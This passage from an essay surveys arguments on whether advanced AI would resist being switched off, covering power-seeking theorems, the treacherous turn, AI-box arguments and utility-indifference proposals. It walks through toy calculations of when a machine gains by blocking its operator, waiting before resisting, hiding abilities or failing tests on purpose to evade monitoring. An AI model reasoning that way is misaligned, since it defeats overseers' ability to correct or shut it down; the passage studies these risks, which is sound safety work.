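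Waser's more interesting argument was about foresight. As he recounted in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), he had offered humans as proof that advanced minds can be sociable. He argued that any intelligence with enough foresight would realise that it can ignore everyone else's interests only until they retaliate. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman countered in 2010 by asking what would happen if the AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarised a presentation in which Fox made the same point, that this self-interested benevolence depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, which they may lack over a superintelligence.

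Waser still believed in 2014 that sociability would win eventually, because many diverse minds do better than a single huge one. But he accepted that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem", and wrote that moral sense, rather than rationality, restrains people. He also relied on foresight, which encourages cooperation because the other party can return the favour later. A machine that people are about to switch off for good can't receive any later favours, so foresight gives it little reason to comply.

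### From one goal to a whole set of goals

Having a reason to stay on does not make a machine dangerous. Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh, for instance, argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that engineers could design self-preservation so that it posed no danger to humans. Thorstad has examined how much separates the reason from the danger. He reconstructs the informal argument in three steps:

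1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving the goal by preserving itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad argues that the first step does not establish the second. The first step considers one goal at a time, but an agent acts on all its goals together, and he notes that some of them, such as respect for human preferences and well-being, may weigh against survival. Even if survival helps an agent play chess, it may not help an agent that aims both to play chess and to obey people. Reaching the second step requires specifying the agent's goals, how much weight each one has and how the agent settles conflicts between them.

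The robot with 1,000 games ahead of it shows why the weights matter. Blocking the operator raised its expected wins from 100 to 760. Suppose the robot also has a penalty for defying a direct order, equal to losing 700 games. Blocking is now worth 60, less than the 100 it gets by standing aside, so it stands aside. If the penalty were 600 games, blocking would be worth 160 and the robot would still resist. Both robots would win the same number of extra games by blocking, but only the one with the larger penalty lets the operator switch it off.

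The third step also leaves out the case that matters to Thorstad, in which carrying on would lead to existential catastrophe and an agent might give way to protect its other goals. He argues that to rule this out, defenders must assume either that the agent places no final value on avoiding such a catastrophe or that its remaining goals often outweigh that value. These are strong assumptions, and neither follows from the fact that survival is useful.

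He is right that the three steps don't establish that catastrophe would follow. But defenders can reply that the unplugging objection is also incomplete, because it works only if people can count on the machine not to resist. The usual justification was that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to resist, and Omohundro's argument removes that justification. Anyone who still wants to rely on unplugging the machine needs evidence that its other goals are strong enough to make it give way at the scale on which it will operate. The robot that counts defiance as 700 lost games doesn't block the operator when it has 1,000 games ahead of it. With 100,000 ahead, it resists, because blocking the operator is worth 79,260 even after the penalty, compared with 10,000 for doing nothing.

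Defenders also reply that a machine causing a catastrophe is likely to be one that cares too little about human welfare or doesn't realise the harm, because a machine that cared a great deal and understood what it was doing would probably have stopped before anyone tried to switch it off. If a machine cares only about calculating the digits of pi, the catastrophe gives it no reason to let itself be switched off, because pi will have the same digits afterwards.

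Thorstad's argument is stronger for a machine that has good goals but has made a mistake. He points out that a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and a machine that cared about people would take that into account. But the request would persuade the machine only if it believed that the people asking knew something it didn't.

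## Do most goals favour staying switched on?

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of Bostrom's claim that survival is useful for a wide range of goals. They describe a simple world mathematically and work out what an ideal agent would do in it.

### A world made of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require resources, such as energy, materials or technology. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total.

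Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can extract resources there that at least replace what it spends getting them, and those resources let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan includes extracting them. This also holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Say the resources would raise its best total elsewhere from 100 to 130. The agent still takes them if the state of the region can change its score by at most 20, but if the region can change the score by 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the agent may leave the region alone.

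In their worked example, each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns all the cells, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert. In a region it does value, it leaves at most one 0. In both cases, the original pattern is lost to anyone who liked it.

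The model supports Bostrom's claim about resources better than his claim about survival. The agent is outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can unplug it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death as a state of some region after which the agent's actions have no effect, but they admit this is ad hoc.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) dealt with shutdown directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which represent a world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible over time. Turner and colleagues kept the world fixed and asked how many reward functions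 would make each action optimal.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can choose a library, a workshop or a garden, and it stays there for ever. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. If someone draws the rewards of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Shutdown is therefore the best choice one time in four. With 99 places to go instead of three, it would be the best choice one time in a hundred.

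These odds depend on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about the next step compares being off with standing at the junction between the three rooms, and it has a one in two chance of preferring shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many possible goals. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then on average the off state is worth 1/2 and the best of the three rooms is worth 3/4, so staying on gives the agent more power.

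Their general theorem requires a symmetry rather than independent draws. The options after staying on must contain a copy of the options after shutdown, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states can match everything the agent could do after shutting down with something it could do after staying on. In the example, swapping "off" and "library" is enough. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the rewards of those two states makes staying on the best choice. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on.

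Here, "most reward functions" favour staying on if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour staying on as favour shutdown. If the final states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. Six put the 10 on the off state and 18 put it on one of the rooms. Even a tie would satisfy the definition, which counts every arrangement equally. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build a machine with a particular goal, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others.

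They applied a version of the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. One move gets the player killed by a ghost, while another leaves thousands of possible futures open, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. They concluded that agents maximising long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able to. But they cautioned that this did not prove superintelligent machines would seek power, because agents rarely observe everything relevant to a real task and rarely learn optimal policies.

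Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power in their sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to save the whales. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it matters less for the unplugging objection, which is about stopping a machine that already misbehaves.

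### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to death has three variants that lead to survival, and no two of those settings share a variant. Then at least three times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

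A simplified Pac-Man game has three endings (death by ghost, apple and cherry), and utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility dies under two of these assignments and survives under four. Survival can also be the more common choice under a rule that maximises nothing, such as one that takes a number from one to six and chooses death only for a one. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

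The extension suggests why the tendency might grow as machines improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of traps and treasure, an older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards. An algorithm that explores further will find a sword in another room, and swapping the rewards for the sword and a nearby key can then make its agent go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable in general, so under most reward settings they would eventually train agents that seek power in the real world. However, people don't choose reward settings at random, and Turner and Tadepalli list an AI aligned with human interests among the cases where their results are not a concern.

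They also warn that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Training uses rewards to adjust a neural network, but this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that trained agents end up with.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close this gap by counting only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. More than one goal usually fits. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When tested with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

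They then imagine that a trained agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training therefore gives no information about the rewards ahead, and they can shuffle those rewards as before. If the agent is patient enough and can keep revisiting any of n states, then among the goals that favour either shutting down or avoiding shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) favour avoiding it. That share is at least 75 percent with three such states and at least 99 percent with 99.

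Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and that no reward is negative. Their model also counts the reward for shutdown only once, while the agent can collect the other rewards repeatedly, so the setup itself favours staying on.

### What training does to the odds

Thorstad uses an example to argue against the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose an agent has learned not to steal garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake, a kind it has never seen. If training gave it no information about new situations, it would have at most an even chance of leaving the snake alone, and each additional option, such as using the snake to scare children, would lower that chance. But real systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.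 A machine that had learned to honour shutdown requests might likewise honour an unfamiliar one. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem doesn't model that problem.

He is right that equal odds are implausible, but the true odds could be worse as well as better. People mostly train machines to finish tasks, so goals that favour staying on could be more common among trained machines than among goals drawn at random.

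*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce harmful goals. A system with harmful, far-reaching goals might behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that motivated it. This counters the claim that training must steer machines away from such goals. However, the argument assumes that the system has already acquired them and understands how its supervisors will react, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

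### One off state or many

The count also depends on how we describe the world. Suppose the agent in the three-room example can choose among nine off states instead of one, and that the machine is equally switched off in all of them. There are now twelve final states, nine of them off, so the chance that shutdown is the best choice rises from one in four to three in four.

Thorstad builds a similar case called Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then teaching machines about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally. But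 then they can no longer count every arrangement of rewards equally, which is how they reached the conclusion about shutdown.

This is a serious objection to treating the fractions as forecasts. Defenders can still say that, in the real world, a running machine has more meaningfully different futures than one that is off. That is plausible, but they have to add it to the theorem as a separate claim about the world.

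### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds that the agent is no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The chess robot made the same kind of choice when it left its plug unguarded to go on playing.

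Gallow does find that rational agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their present desires, and that give them more choices later. The last bias explains the example with the rooms. If staying on led to one fixed outcome, the agent would have an even chance of preferring it to shutdown. The later choice between three rooms raises that chance to three in four. Gallow insists that a bias towards later choices is not the same as a bias towards survival, though both may favour the same option in particular decisions. They clearly seem to do so when shutdown is permanent, since it ends all the agent's later choices. But his point about the drawbacks of resisting still applies if resistance is difficult or risky.

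In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. He argues that it needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Two candidates are that the action makes success more probable and that it fits the goal, and Sharadin concludes that both undermine the alarming conclusions. This objection applies less to the theorems than to Bostrom's informal version, because the theorems compare the total reward or utility of whole courses of action and don't need a separate notion of promotion.

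In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers Gallow and Thorstad without counting states. He compares the sets of results that an agent could bring about. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one result is available to it, though that result may be a gamble over several outcomes. If a surviving agent could get the same result by sitting idle, survival gives it that option and others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the extra options let it improve the chances of any outcome it might prefer, it will almost certainly choose survival, and will accept some small risk to get it. This holds even if one dead end is described as nine, provided that a surviving agent could bring about any of the nine.

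Tarsney cautions that this result may have limited predictive value, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so often neither option gives the agent more power. He expects the result to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The assumption about sitting idle also matters when people have ordered the shutdown. A machine that refuses the order and then does nothing has still disobeyed. If the machine cares whether it obeys, shutting down gives it something it can't get by staying on, and Tarsney's proof no longer applies.

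## Whether a machine would see the unplugging coming

A robot that could play a thousand more games of chess if it stayed on has a reason to protect its plug. But that reason won't stop people from unplugging it if they can always do so before it realises they are coming. The anticipation reply is that people can't count on moving first, because a capable agent would foresee being switched off and act before people knew they needed to unplug it.

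A program might predict its own shutdown without caring about it, and a robot that cares about staying on might not know that pulling the plug would turn it off. The anticipation reply concerns a machine that has both the motive and the foresight, and that can also tell what would worry people and avoid doing it.

### The argument on the Extropians list

In August 1996 Robin Hanson, later an economist, argued on the Extropians list that legal and military deterrence were robust ways to prevent violence. Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, asked whether he meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal. Hanson (1996) replied under the same title that he did. In the worst case, he wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it", and if that didn't deter it, people might kill all its kin as well.

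Bostrom answered on 3 September that this would work against some machines. He accepted that a moderately superhuman AI that misbehaved in a laboratory "would be switched off", and he thought one that ran a banking system could do great economic damage but could hardly destroy everything. He was more worried about a machine a million times faster than a human brain. It might gradually change a society's attitudes and policies through suggestions that seemed reasonable, while looking like "a perfectly decent machine". If there were only one such machine and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

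Bostrom said this depended on how much sociology and psychology the machine could discover in a few years that people didn't already know. That is still a good question to ask anyone who makes the argument. If societies are too chaotic for anyone to steer, a faster mind may not steer them much better. He also thought it mattered how close humanity already was to a disaster, since the closer it was, the less it would take to cause one.

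Hanson conceded that people would be at the mercy of one hostile AI far ahead of the rest of the world, but he expected rival AIs to be close enough in ability to police each other. Bostrom replied that an AI might redesign itself, use its new intelligence to find further improvements, and pull away from its rivals. The contest "would be over before anyone except the AI had realised it had begun". If progress was slower, there would be other AIs, but people would have built them using the first one's discoveries. These AIs might inherit its values and could then agree with it about getting rid of humans.

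Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber, expected an AI that could improve itself to need only weeks, not decades. Clemmensen warned that the AI would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively wanted to preserve it. Bostrom still took rapid change seriously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that in a leap lasting minutes, hours or days "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel (2015) quoted the passage in a review and called it extremely slanted.

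The best reply in 1996 came from a subscriber, Forste (1996), who accepted in *Thinking about the future* that a superintelligence could manipulate a society but doubted that it would want to. He argued that destroying civilisation would get in the way of many other projects that needed human cooperation. Most people with a taste for violence restrain it for the sake of money, sex and influence, and he expected greater intelligence to strengthen that restraint.

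Forste's argument, like Waser's later case for sociable machines, works only while the machine needs others' cooperation. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, adds that an agent which deals fairly until it can take more by force need not have been pretending, since its circumstances may have changed while its goals stayed the same. Clemmensen's point about side effects also weakens Forste's argument, because a machine can do enormous harm even if destruction isn't one of its goals.

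### Arguing with a machine in a box

In December 1999 Ken Clements, an Extropians subscriber, reported that he and others had found a way around every method they had proposed for preventing runaway AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, replied that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He imagined guarding a machine with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. It would run on an isolated computer and communicate only through text, a restriction he thought unrealistic for the first such machine. If he began absolutely determined to keep it in, he thought it might be a fair fight. But he expected to lose eventually if he let it talk and didn't "just smash the box with a sledgehammer". He believed he would have no chance against something far more intelligent.

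In Yudkowsky's scenario, the sledgehammer would still destroy the machine, but the guard stops wanting to use it before the machine has done anything that would justify smashing it. The unplugging objection assumes that someone would be willing to stop the machine, and that assumption fails here.

He then added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend, and that this was the correct thing to do. This makes his forecast less useful as evidence, because someone who already believes in releasing the AI is easy to persuade, and he was predicting his own behaviour rather than reporting a trial. He argued that anyone self-aware enough to put up a fight would probably agree with him, but gave little support for that in the message. Goertzel, who knew him at the time, recalls that he seemed more excited than frightened by superintelligence in those years, and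 later became more impressed by how hard it would be to make one friendly and keep it friendly.

A laboratory could also avoid relying on one person's resolve by giving the switch to somebody who never talks to the machine, or by requiring a second person to agree before anyone relaxes the restrictions. The machine would then have to influence people it couldn't address directly, which is harder, though colleagues who talk to it could still pass on its arguments.

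### The treacherous turn

Bostrom named the general pattern the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its goals.

The passage, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with a story about how careful people might fail to foresee this. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at innocent civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, find that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and let it out. Anyone who objects has to contend with a history of false alarms, a clear trend, powerful industries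 and excellent test results. The trend is real, but it comes from earlier machines that couldn't work out what the tests were for.

Soares and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of utility functions. Suppose an agent maximises a function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. It might maximise U* only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then return to U. Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for deception would solve this. The agent would still gain by making its programmers believe that U and U* were the same, so it would look for ways to mislead them that fell outside the penalty's definition of deception.

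An AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm too early. If it suspected that programmers were inspecting its internal workings, it might also adjust its thinking.

Bostrom also describes a turn in which the AI is sincere at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it can't yet get away with this, it hides the idea until it can. The earlier tests were accurate when they were run, but the machine had not yet had the idea.

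### When waiting pays

A machine has a reason to wait and act later only if it meets four conditions.

1. It knows that people can switch it off.
2. It cares about outcomes some way into the future.
3. It can predict what would alarm people.
4. It expects a better chance of success later than it has now.

Suppose such a machine wants a prize worth 100 that people would refuse to give it. It gets nothing if it fails or if people switch it off first. If it openly resists today, it has a 5 percent chance of success. If it waits, it has an 80 percent chance of surviving until it is stronger, and would then have a 90 percent chance of success. It can also cooperate permanently, which is worth 30.

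- Resist openly now: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Wait, then resist: 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72
- Cooperate permanently: 30

Suppose a machine has an 80 percent chance of surviving the wait and values success at 100 and permanent cooperation at 30. If it expects only a 30 percent chance of succeeding later, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, so it cooperates permanently. The two plans are equal when later success has a probability of 37.5 percent, and above that the machine waits.

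People can change the other figures too. If better monitoring cut the machine's chance of surviving the wait from 80 to 30 percent, waiting would be worth 27, even though the monitors would still miss three such machines in ten. Offering the machine more than 72 for its cooperation would have the same effect, if people could provide that much and the machine believed them. Impatience also matters. If the machine valued a prize 10 percent less for each year of delay, and could have the 30 at once, it would wait eight years for its opportunity but not nine.

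Open resistance is a poor choice in all these cases, so a machine that plans to resist later behaves until then like one that will always cooperate. It obeys instructions and accepts corrections. It may even go through a shutdown drill without complaint if it expects people to turn it back on. The anticipation reply thus undermines the premise of notice, because even attentive operators can find nothing wrong when the machine chooses its behavior knowing that they are watching.

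The assumption that people would be willing to switch the machine off is also weaker, for a related reason. A waiting machine has an incentive to be useful and pleasant, so the people who would have to switch it off see a product with a good record. Anyone who wanted to switch it off on a suspicion would have to justify the shutdown to colleagues and customers who had never had any trouble with it.

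The calculation uses the machine's estimates, which may be wrong. If the machine believed that open resistance had an 80 percent chance of success, it would resist at once, since 80 is more than 72. But if the true chance were 5 percent, people would very probably stop it and learn what it wanted. To stay hidden, a machine therefore has to be good at judging its own strength as well as at hiding.

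### Machines that know nothing about people

Some sceptics answer that nobody needs to build a machine that meets the third condition. An AI that designs molecules or analyses medical data has to understand chemistry or statistics, but it doesn't need to understand what people are thinking or how to persuade them, or to have a camera pointed at the person beside the switch. It couldn't plead to be left on at the right moment, because it wouldn't know that someone was about to switch it off. The sceptics add that it would take an extraordinary coincidence for a machine that knew nothing about people to invent an elaborate deception while programmers were checking its goals for signs of one.

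The sceptics are right about a system like that. The four conditions describe abilities that a machine must be given or must learn, and an engineer who keeps them out has answered the anticipation reply without solving any problem about motives. This is a good reason to use narrow systems where they are good enough.

Keeping the knowledge from a machine is harder than leaving off the camera, though. A machine can learn from a maintenance schedule, or from gaps in its own records, that people switch it off. Scientific papers contain a lot of information about the people who wrote them, and a team that considers its system harmless may see no reason to keep it off the internet. The answer also doesn't apply to the most widely used systems. A general assistant has to understand what people want and how they will react to what it says, and it learns this from vast amounts of human writing, including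 stories about machines that people try to switch off.

### Whether early attempts would give it away

Other sceptics accept that a machine might learn to deceive people but expect it to do so badly at first. Lying well takes a detailed understanding of the listener and a good memory for what one has already said. A machine would presumably tell some obvious lies before it managed a convincing one. People would catch these and be warned while they could still switch it off.

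This is plausible if abilities grow gradually and machines try to deceive people as soon as they see any advantage in it. It is less plausible if a machine is cautious, because a machine that realises it lies badly has a reason to stay honest until it can lie better, just as it has a reason not to resist openly at 5 percent. The sponsor's AI wouldn't give this kind of warning either, because it has nothing to hide until it is already very capable.

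A machine may also become misleading without ever trying to lie. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings of its advice. Customers can't always tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, so training rewards both. The assistant gets better at sounding right from its first day, so someone waiting for it to switch from honesty to clumsy lying would see no such change.

For an early failure to be a useful warning, people also have to find out why it happened. If a laboratory catches its machine lying and retrains it until monitoring detects no more lies, the retraining may have removed the dishonesty, or it may have taught the machine which lies the monitoring detects.

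### What a clean record is worth

Danaher objects that Bostrom's argument makes good behaviour worthless as evidence of safety. He compares the argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that apparently pointless suffering counts against the existence of God. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to tell whether the suffering is pointless. In the same way, people who accept Bostrom's treacherous turn cannot infer that a machine is safe from the fact that it seems safe.

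Danaher sees two ways to take this. One is to treat it as a reductio, an argument whose absurd consequences show that it is wrong. If good behaviour is no evidence that an AI is safe, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already be only pretending to be safe, and engineers could not rely on the testing that has worked well so far. The other is to accept the argument and worry even more than Bostrom does, enough to shut down all AI research immediately. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he thinks people who argue about superintelligence need to decide how much weight to give a mere possibility.

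How much a good record should reassure a laboratory depends on how often a waiting machine would slip up, so the argument doesn't have to lead to either extreme. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that its machine is waiting at 10 percent and believes a trustworthy machine would always pass its tests. If a waiting machine would fail each test half the time, five passes in a row lower the estimate to about 0.3 percent. If it would fail one test in a hundred, a hundred passes lower the estimate only to about 4 percent. If it would never fail, the estimate stays at 10 percent no matter how many tests the machine passes.

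Watson is clearly a reassuring case. Its engineers had no reason to think that it could predict what would alarm them, and it had nothing to gain by waiting. More capable systems are a less certain case because, as Bostrom suggests, a machine might conceal its abilities. But it has to acquire an ability before it can hide it. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment when an AI has first realised that it should deceive people and hasn't yet hidden the evidence, though he thinks it might do so quickly.

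The general claim is easier to test than any one machine's intentions. Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He proposed experiments on AIs less intelligent than people, to find out when agents turn on their makers and whether their relationship with those makers affects this. Researchers have since run similar experiments. Unlike the philosophical argument, these can show whether machines ever behave well only while someone is watching. A good result for a weak machine still might not hold for a stronger one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, also notes that a model may behave differently if it has reason to believe it is being tested. Testers therefore need to know how well the model can tell a test from ordinary use before they can interpret a pass.

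In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built a numerical model of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel and found that differences in expert judgement on such questions could greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

An operator who takes the anticipation reply seriously can't wait for proof. The switch is most reliable while the machine is weak, and at that stage the machine may not have done anything wrong. One answer is to replace every system on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects it. In the example, that would lower the machine's chance of surviving until it was strong. But Bostrom pointed out that an AI might not mind termination if it expected its makers to give the next one a similar goal. It might even break down in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it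 would trust its successor more.

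## Early proposals for a machine that does not mind being switched off

A machine is easier to replace on a fixed schedule if it has a reason to keep to the schedule. Omohundro told an audience in Memphis that a chess robot would resist being unplugged. Sixteen days later, in March 2008, he described an attempt to design one that would switch itself off.

### One year, one match

In *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, the transcript of a talk to the World Transhumanist Association on 19 March 2008, Omohundro (2009) asked how to build a system that was "smart but definitely harmless". His proposed machine could run only on particular hardware. It would study chess for a year, play the reigning world champion once, and then turn itself off. Its utility function would give a terrible score to leaving its hardware or running for longer than a year.

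Omohundro had expected it to be trivial to design a chess robot that would not resist being switched off. An ordinary chess robot resists shutdown because it always has more games to win. The proposed robot has only one match to play, after which staying on can only reduce its utility.

Carl Shulman pointed out a possible flaw. When the machine is about to turn itself off, it still assigns some probability to its model of the world being wrong. The champion may have been an impostor, the match may have taken place in a simulation, or the year may not be over. The machine can't correct a mistake after switching itself off, so it may do better to stay on and investigate.

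Omohundro thought a well-informed machine would have grounds for these doubts, far-fetched as they sound. Lord Kelvin is famous for declaring in 1900 that physics had nothing new to discover, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. Physicists still don't know what dark matter and dark energy are, and Bostrom has argued that, under certain assumptions, people are probably living in a simulation. Omohundro feared that the machine might use up all the resources in the universe on its investigations, and he admitted that the objection "shook me up".

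### How much checking is worth it

Omohundro gave no figures, but an example shows how the objection works. Suppose the machine assigns a one-in-a-million probability to having made a mistake. It would lose a billion units of utility by switching off wrongly, and 100 by running a check that settled the matter.

- Switch off now: 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = an expected loss of 1,000
- Check first: a loss of 100

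The machine checks, but this doesn't show that it would keep checking forever. Suppose each check costs 100 and halves the remaining doubt. The first check saves an expected 500, the second 250 and the third 125. A fourth would save only 62.5, so the machine stops after three and turns itself off. If a wrong shutdown cost a trillion instead of a billion, it would stop after thirteen.

A machine will keep checking forever if checking doesn't reduce its utility, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, or if every check raises new and equally serious doubts. Omohundro's machine, however, loses utility by running past the year. Even if it assigns a small probability to the year not being over, its expected penalty for continuing is close to the full penalty. Whether Shulman's objection succeeds therefore depends on how the designers weigh a late shutdown against a mistaken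 one.

They could still get those weights wrong, and the machine would then harm people in ways it doesn't take into account. A check that lowers the machine's utility by 100 units might use a month of a city's electricity. Even three checks could be a disaster if the machine is powerful and its utility function leaves out what other people need.

As another remedy, Omohundro considered giving the machine no utility if the world was not as its designers thought. For example, suppose the machine believes there is a 99 percent chance that it is in a simulation, where nothing it does has any value. In the ordinary world, switching off on time is worth 10, and staying on to investigate is worth 9.

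- Switch off: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.10
- Investigate: 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.09

The machine switches off, and would do so given any chance, however small, that it is in the ordinary world. Omohundro compared this to *The Matrix*, in which characters can choose between a pleasant simulation and an unpleasant reality. He found it disturbing that a machine's desires might affect its beliefs about the world, but its beliefs don't have to change. It can think that it is probably in a simulation and still act as if it weren't, because only the ordinary world affects its choice.

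That is what the designers want when the machine is deciding whether to switch off. But a machine that ignores every possibility its designers overlooked also has no reason to respond when one of those possibilities turns out to be real. This would be a serious fault in a machine that ran a power grid, though it matters little in a chess match.

### Tyler's answer

Tim Tyler replied to the March 2008 talk in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated essay that he also presented as a video. He began with a gold-mining machine that might dig up the whole planet and would resist being switched off because stopping would slow production. One solution was to give the machine human values from the start, but Tyler expected this to be so difficult that less careful builders would finish first. He chose a simpler aim, a machine that stops at a set time or on request. People could then stop it, change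 its goals and restart it as a crude way of steering it.

He assumed that engineers could give a machine any utility function they liked. This is a large assumption for systems that learn their behaviour from data, but Omohundro's design also depended on it.

Tyler called Omohundro's analysis "sloppy". He argued that a well-built machine would let doubts stop it from switching off only if it had good evidence for them. That isn't enough by itself, because in the example a one-in-a-million doubt already justified checking. His better reply was that the designers choose how much the machine loses from a wrong shutdown. They can keep the utility of being off equal to the expected utility of being on "at all times". The machine then loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown, so it has no reason to spend 100 units avoiding one.

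The same change would stop the chess robot from blocking its operator's way to the socket. The robot could win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, and it was willing to give up 50 of those wins to cut its chance of being unplugged from 90 to 20 percent. If it values being off as highly as staying on, it gains nothing by lowering that chance.

- Do nothing: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000
- Block the way: 0.8 × 950 + 0.2 × 950 = 950

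The robot gets on with its chess. It doesn't have to care about the operator or understand why anyone wants to unplug it.

Assigning equal utility to being on and being off works for a machine that waits for someone else to switch it off. But it gives Omohundro's machine no reason to switch itself off when the year ends. For that, being off must then have at least slightly higher utility than being on. If the designers let that advantage apply too early, the machine will have an incentive to be shut down before it has done its work.

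### Equal to what?

Tyler didn't explain how to calculate the matching utility. People argued about this in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post in which Armstrong proposed a similar scheme. One commenter thought it should be fairly simple to set the two utilities equal and rely on the machine not to interfere, since interfering takes effort. Armstrong replied that being off and being on each cover many different outcomes, so the designers have to decide which ones to match.

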